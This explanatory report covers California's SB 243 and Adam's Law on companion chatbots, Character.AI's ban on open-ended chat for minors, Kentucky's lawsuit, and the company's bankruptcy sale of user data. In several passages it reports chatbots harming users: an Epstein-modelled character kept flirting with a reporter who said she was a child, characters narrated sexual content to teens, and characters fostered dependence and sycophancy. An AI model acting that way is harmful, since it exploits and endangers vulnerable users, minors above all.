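Some duties under SB 243 apply whatever the user's age. An operator must disclose that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was. The operator must also warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. It may not let a chatbot talk to users without maintaining a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the details on its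 website.

The law sets no standard for how well the protocol has to work, as *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) also points out. This matters for Character.AI because Harrison Dupré found in 2024 that its helpline pop-up rarely appeared. A court could decide that an operator "maintains" a protocol simply by having one, or it could require the protocol to work.

Three more duties apply only if the operator knows a user is a minor. It must tell the user that they are talking to AI, even if nobody would mistake the chatbot for a human. At least every three hours during a continuing conversation, it must remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing "visual material of sexually explicit conduct" or directly telling the minor to engage in such conduct.

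That last duty is narrower than it appears in most summaries. Character.AI's characters communicate mainly in text, so one that narrates a sex scene to a 15-year-old produces no visual material, and it may never tell the user to do anything. The sexual conversations in Garcia's complaint could therefore fall largely outside the duty.

A news report, *California becomes first state to regulate AI companion chatbots*, also says SB 243 forbids chatbots to pose as healthcare professionals, but the enacted text contains no such rule. A separate California law addresses false medical credentials, the subject of Paxton's second inquiry.

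From 1 July 2027, operators must report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must say how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The California Department of Public Health says it plans to use the data for policy recommendations.

A July 2025 draft of the bill would have required operators to report how often suicidal thoughts came up and whether the user or the chatbot raised them, and to submit to regular outside audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The legislature dropped both requirements. Without them, a count of referrals is hard to interpret, because a low number could result from either a faulty pop-up or users who seldom need help. The law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation, but the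 Daily Journal notes that it gives no guidance on which methods qualify.

SB 243 gives injured people a private right of action, meaning they can sue under the statute themselves, and names no public agency to enforce it. They can ask for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The text does not explain how to count violations. If a court counted each missed break reminder as one, a teenager who could show injury from 20 missed reminders would be owed at least $20,000. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) advised operators to comply promptly because of the risk of such claims. The law also leaves other remedies in place, so a family can still bring a product liability case like Garcia's.

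### A 15-year-old with an adult's birth date

Under SB 243, a 15-year-old in California who opens an account on a companion chatbot service with a birth date that makes her 19 gets the same protections as an adult: the crisis protocol, the warning about minors and, if the chatbot could pass for a person, a notice that it is not one. The operator doesn't have to check her age, remind her to take breaks or apply the measures against sexual content.

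Her mother then finds the account and writes to the company with her daughter's real age. Now that the company knows her age, it has to tell the girl that she is talking to AI, start the three-hourly reminders and take measures against explicit images. If it does nothing and the girl suffers an injury as a result, she can sue.

Under SB 243, a minor can still keep her account. She can talk to a character for five hours on a school night, dismiss the one reminder, and carry on a romance with it in text. The character can remember all of it the next day and send her a notification asking where she has been. The law does not require a parent's consent for any of this or give a parent the right to read the conversations.

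The word "knows" also gives operators a reason not to check users' ages, because a company that checks takes on duties that a company with only a birth-date box can avoid. If the girl had told a character that she was in ninth grade, her lawyers might argue that the company knew her age. The operator would reply that no employee had read the message, and SB 243 does not define knowledge.

### Character.AI's existing safeguards and its compliance

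Character.AI already had some version of most of what California demanded.

| SB 243 duty | Character.AI's earlier safeguard | What the law added |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the chatbot is not human | Disclaimers, expanded in late 2024 | Very little |
| Refer users with suicidal thoughts to a crisis service | Helpline pop-up | A published protocol, without which the service may not operate |
| Remind known minors to take a break | Notice after an hour's session | A reminder at least every three hours for as long as the chat goes on |
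| Limit sexual content for known minors | Separate teen model, trained to avoid suggestive replies | Very little, since the model's aim was broader |
| Warn that chatbots may not suit some minors | Age rating in Apple's store | A warning on the service itself |
| Report to the state from July 2027 | None announced | Yearly figures on crisis referrals |

The law's main effect on the company was to make these safeguards enforceable. After 1 January 2026, any injured user in California, adult or minor, could sue for damages if a helpline pop-up failed to appear.

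The duties towards known minors had much less effect. Character.AI had stopped offering them open-ended chat in November 2025, five weeks before SB 243 took effect, which left few long conversations to interrupt with reminders. The duties didn't cover teenagers who still passed as adults, because the company didn't know they were minors. The ban on open-ended chat went well beyond anything SB 243 required.

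There is little public evidence of how Character.AI has complied with SB 243 since January 2026. Another operator, Inflection AI, has published a *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* that describes safety tests on its models and explains that its chatbot, Pi, interrupts conversations that could encourage suicide. Character.AI's Safety Center, which the archiving service ConductAtlas captured in September 2026, describes how parents can receive weekly activity reports but does not mention SB 243. The company could publish its protocol on another page, so this omission doesn't prove a violation.

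Independent testing cannot yet fill the gap either. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) found that no existing benchmark tested companion apps and general-purpose models on the same conversations. The first official figures will come in the reports that start in July 2027.

### Adam's Law

By then California will have replaced part of SB 243. On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, which the legislature named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI, whose chatbot Raine had used, supported the bill.

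Adam's Law removes operators' incentive to avoid learning users' ages. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), deletes the three duties towards known minors and instead requires operators to determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. According to Eichen and Leong, the state's proposed regulations reject self-declared ages, so a typed birth date will probably not be enough when someone uses a chatbot through a web browser. In apps, operators will mostly rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system or app store.

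From 1 July 2027, the default settings will limit the 15-year-old to one hour per session and two hours a day, and will turn off notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent will be able to change these settings. She will still be allowed to have open-ended chats with a character, but the operator must take reasonable measures to stop characters from expressing romantic interest in her or claiming to be human. If she dies or seriously harms herself because of her conversations, the operator must keep the relevant records for at least three years, which would help a parent in Garcia's position. Public prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation.

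SB 243's duties towards known minors end on 1 January 2027, but the child protections that replace them do not begin until July. For those six months, California will require neither the old break reminders nor the new time limits.

Adam's Law requires much less of operators that keep children out. They need only determine users' ages and publicly describe how they do it. Character.AI had chosen to keep children out of open-ended chat more than nine months before Newsom signed the law. Whether it qualifies for the lighter rules depends on whether the features it still offers teenagers count as companion chatbots.

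## The end of open-ended chat for under-18s, and what became of it

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, it would limit their chats to two hours a day and lower that limit in stages. The ban went further than the company's earlier safeguards for teenagers, which had mostly changed what characters wrote to them or what their parents found out.

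### What minors kept, and how the company would find them

Minors could keep their accounts. The company promised them ways to make videos, stories and streams with characters, as Nolan reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (2025). They could also reread their old conversations, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*.

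The company's age assurance started with an in-house model that estimates whether a user is under 18 from their conversations, activity on the service and connected social media accounts. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* adds that the model also uses the type of character a user talks to. The company combined the model with outside tools such as Persona, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. If it was still unsure, it could ask for a face scan or a government ID (TechBriefly's *character ai to end chatbot access for users under 18*, 2025).

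A 15-year-old's messages could therefore reveal her age even if she had entered an adult's birth date. The system would also mistake some adults for minors and some minors for adults. *Character.AI is banning minors from interacting with its chatbots* notes that face scans can't always tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, and that many people object to uploading an ID. The article also says the company was setting up an AI safety lab.

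Ending minors' chats also weakened the incentive that SB 243 gave the company not to learn its users' ages.

### The company's reasons

The announcement cited news reports, questions from regulators, and feedback from safety experts and parents. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes the company's concerns about the content teenagers might encounter and the effect of open-ended chat on them "even when content controls work perfectly". The company was giving up an assumption behind its teen model and filters, that a chat is safe for a teenager if the character's messages are appropriate. Families had been arguing in court for a year that the product's design caused the harm, but the company did not give their lawsuits as a reason.

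Karandeep Anand, the chief executive, told TIME in November that the timing had nothing to do with the legal cases. He stressed that Garcia's lawsuit was filed before he took charge. He said one factor was new research suggesting that the long-term effects of talking to chatbots could be unhealthy or were not fully understood. He pointed to work by OpenAI and Anthropic on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them.

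Neither part of this answer is very convincing. Anand inherited Garcia's case in June 2025, and it was still heading for trial when he announced the ban. Three more families sued that September, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). One of those cases concerns Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old who died by suicide in November 2023. The research does not by itself explain why the company drew the line at 18, because adults are exposed to sycophancy too.

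Anand also told TIME that he was willing to lose some users and was betting on more compelling features to replace the chats. His confidence came partly from watching his six-year-old daughter tell stories with characters, which she does under supervision on his account because the service doesn't admit children under 13. He expected the ban to end once the technology had improved, saying "we will bring those experiences back."

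### The weeks before the announcement

The company made its decision during an unusually bad two months:

- **11 September:** the FTC announces its orders to Character.AI and six other companies.
- **15–16 September:** the three new families sue, in Colorado and New York.
- **16 September:** Garcia and other parents testify in the Senate.
- **By 1 October:** Character.AI removes Disney characters at Disney's demand.
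- **13 October:** California enacts SB 243.
- **26 October:** answers to the FTC fall due, counting from its announcement.
- **28 October:** two senators announce the GUARD Act.
- **29 October:** Character.AI announces the ban.

The ban came after all of these events, but the latest, such as the GUARD Act's announcement, came too late to have much influence on it. Some of what would replace the chats also already existed, since Character.AI had launched a social feed in August, before the FTC sent its orders.

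No law in force at the time required the ban, and neither did SB 243, which had yet to take effect. The FTC had only asked for information. However, the two Texas families' December 2024 list of safer designs began with restricting the product to adults. The GUARD Act would have imposed a ban nationwide, and Anand told TIME that he welcomed it. He worried that teenagers would otherwise move to less careful competitors.

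Of the four tests, the company's own explanation is the most direct evidence. It gave regulators' questions as a reason, and may well have meant more regulators than the FTC. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) recounts that several states had begun investigating Character.AI after Garcia sued. Kentucky's lawyers were consulting sources for their complaint by 21 October, eight days before the announcement. They also relied on confidential documents that the company had given the state. If Kentucky already had those documents at the time of the announcement, it was a more immediate threat than an FTC study, but the public version of the complaint doesn't show when it received them.

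The company's silence about the lawsuits is weak evidence of its motives, since a defendant has good reason not to credit the people suing it. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) thought the timing suggested a pragmatic motive.

Commercial considerations may also explain the ban. SiliconANGLE reported that it affected about 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users, a figure that presumably leaves out teenagers who had registered as adults. Giving up a tenth of its users is a real loss, but a much smaller one than the service's reputation as a place for teenagers would suggest.

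PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out that a companion app's computing costs rise with every conversation, so teenagers who chatted for free for over an hour a day would also have been expensive. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reports that the company's executives had discussed raising a few hundred million dollars and had talked to possible buyers. The search for money could have been a reason to keep under-18s, because investors like a growing user base, or to ban them, because investors dislike lawsuits over children's deaths. Nothing the company has published links the ban to its costs.

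Character.AI's reputation was also suffering. Disney had complained that chatbots using its characters were sometimes sexually exploitative and were damaging Disney's name. In October the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child. Character.AI later took it down. Such coverage is hard to separate from legal pressure, since reporters covered the lawsuits and lawyers cited the reporting.

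### Criticism of the ban

Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" in a statement quoted by Nolan. She objected that the company had not explained how it would verify ages or protect users' privacy while doing so. She also asked what would happen to teenagers who had become emotionally dependent on characters and suddenly lost them.

The company partly addressed the last point by reducing chat time gradually. It gave teenagers 27 days' notice and let them keep reading their old conversations. This was gentler than an overnight cut-off, but four weeks may not be long for someone in the state of mind of Sewell Setzer, who wrote that he could not go a day without his character.

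Jain complained more broadly that the features that encourage dependence stayed in place for adults. An 18-year-old could still talk all night to a character that said it loved him. She told Bloomberg Law that the next wave of lawsuits would probably concern harm to adults (Watwe, *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*). *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) describes measures the company announced in 2026 that could help adults too, including more support for users who express suicidal thoughts and closer monitoring of conversations. These measures address crises and rule-breaking, not attachment.

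There is little good evidence of how well the ban worked. For a *60 Minutes* report broadcast on 7 December 2025, researchers logged in with a fake age, clicked past a suicide-help message and kept chatting. Kentucky's complaint cites this as proof that the changes failed. But the complaint dates the test only to some time after the announcement, so the researchers may have logged in before the 25 November cut-off. An age model also has very little data on a tester who creates a new account, compared with a teenager who has chatted for weeks.

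Kentucky also alleged in January 2026 that children could still reach open-ended chat by entering a false birth date, and that ways around the checks were widely known. It made these claims "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they expect to prove later, and did not describe any test of its own. The company has not published figures on how many minors its model has identified.

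Kentucky also criticizes Stories, a feature minors could still use, in which a teenager picks a scenario and two AI characters act it out. The state alleges that some of these stories depict explicit relationships and violence. If so, the company had stopped teenagers from chatting with characters but was still showing them the content that worried parents.

### Kentucky's lawsuit

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies, Shazeer and De Freitas on 8 January 2026, the day after the company told a Florida court that it was settling with Garcia. A settlement with families does not stop a state from suing, and Coleman could seek remedies that the families had given up by settling.

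Coleman mainly claims that the company broke Kentucky's consumer protection law by presenting the service as safe when it knew otherwise. The complaint quotes a promise on the company's website that the product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others." This sort of claim uses the company's own content policies as evidence against it. Coleman has to prove only that the company misled the public or treated it unfairly, not that a chatbot caused anyone's death.

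Coleman also alleges that the company collected children's conversations, including disclosures about their health and feelings, and used them to improve its model without their parents' consent. One claim relies on a Kentucky privacy law that had taken effect a week earlier, on 1 January. Like the federal children's privacy rule, the law gives special protection to data from children under 13, so it would do little to protect a 15-year-old.

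Coleman asked for $2,000 for each wilful violation, the return of the company's profits from the conduct, and a permanent injunction. The injunction matters most for the ban. In his complaint, Coleman called Character.AI's changes "late, vague, and voluntary" and argued that the company could reverse them at any time. In Kentucky, breaking an injunction can cost a company up to $25,000 per violation. Anand had already told TIME that he expected typed chat to return for minors, so a reversal was plausible.

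### Bankruptcy and the states' conditions

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 to sell itself under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would shut the service down if nobody made a suitable offer.

Legal trouble was only part of the cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. The company told the court that its high costs, together with possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators, had left it unable to generate enough cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Colin Adams, then chief executive, gave the court a declaration on the company's finances. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company acknowledged enormous legal costs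 in its filings but described a business that would have been unsustainable even without them.

The bankruptcy put the ban at risk because no court had ordered it and a new owner could drop it. On 14 October, 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice asking that any sale include protections for children and consumers. They said their investigation had found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. According to the Illinois Attorney General, they also warned that the restrictions on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them.

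The states set nine conditions for anyone acquiring the service and its users' data. Judge Brendan Shannon indicated on 30 October that he would overrule objections to the sale procedures, and he approved the procedures on 4 November. The next day the company filed a 48-page model contract for buyers. Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) found that it contained none of the nine conditions. Under the contract, an attorney general's investigation would not count as a serious problem with the assets. Rijo noted that the judge could still add privacy terms to the order approving a sale.

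In its court notice, reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company proposes to sell the assets "free and clear" of claims as far as bankruptcy law allows. Kentucky had asked for an injunction binding the company's successors but had not won one before the bankruptcy. A state could still sue a new owner for breaking the law, but it could not easily hold that owner to a promise Character.AI had made in a blog post.

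### The sale

On 14 November the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder for the app and its users' data, at $10 million in cash plus some liabilities. The LLC had been formed in Delaware the day before. According to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026), the judge made the company reveal that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind the bidder.

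Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that that opening offer placed no privacy limits on the buyer. The data covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to Duncan (2026) in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*, written for Oregon's justice department. The ban had stopped these minors from chatting but had not erased their earlier chats.

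On 20 November the states asked Shannon to exclude from the sale certain sensitive data and the AI models trained on that data. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) explains why they wanted the models excluded too. The company acknowledges that it trains models on users' conversations, and a model can retain personal details after its owner deletes the original chats. The states cited earlier cases in which the FTC made companies destroy models as well as data, including a 2022 order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over a weight-loss app for children. By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale, and the court had a privacy ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, to advise on it.

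The company announced the auction result on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims.

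Under the terms announced that day, Smirks and Pangs will not receive under-18 users' accounts or data. This is a substantial change from the opening offer. The states probably deserve much of the credit, because the change came within three weeks of that offer, while they were objecting, and gives them part of what they had asked for. The company did not give a reason for the change.

The exclusion has two large gaps. The company treats a 15-year-old as an adult if she registered as one and its age model failed to detect her, so the buyer will get her conversations. The buyer will also get the models, whatever the company trained them on.

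Smirks and Pangs has also committed, in the company's words, to "maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of Character.AI. The announcement does not mention the ban on open-ended chat or whether the new owner will let teenagers open new accounts. If the new owner brings back open-ended chat for teenagers, California's Adam's Law will restrict it from July 2027 but not prohibit it.

The states were still objecting after the auction. Shannon is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete them around 31 December. If the sale to Smirks and Pangs falls through, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, can buy the service instead.
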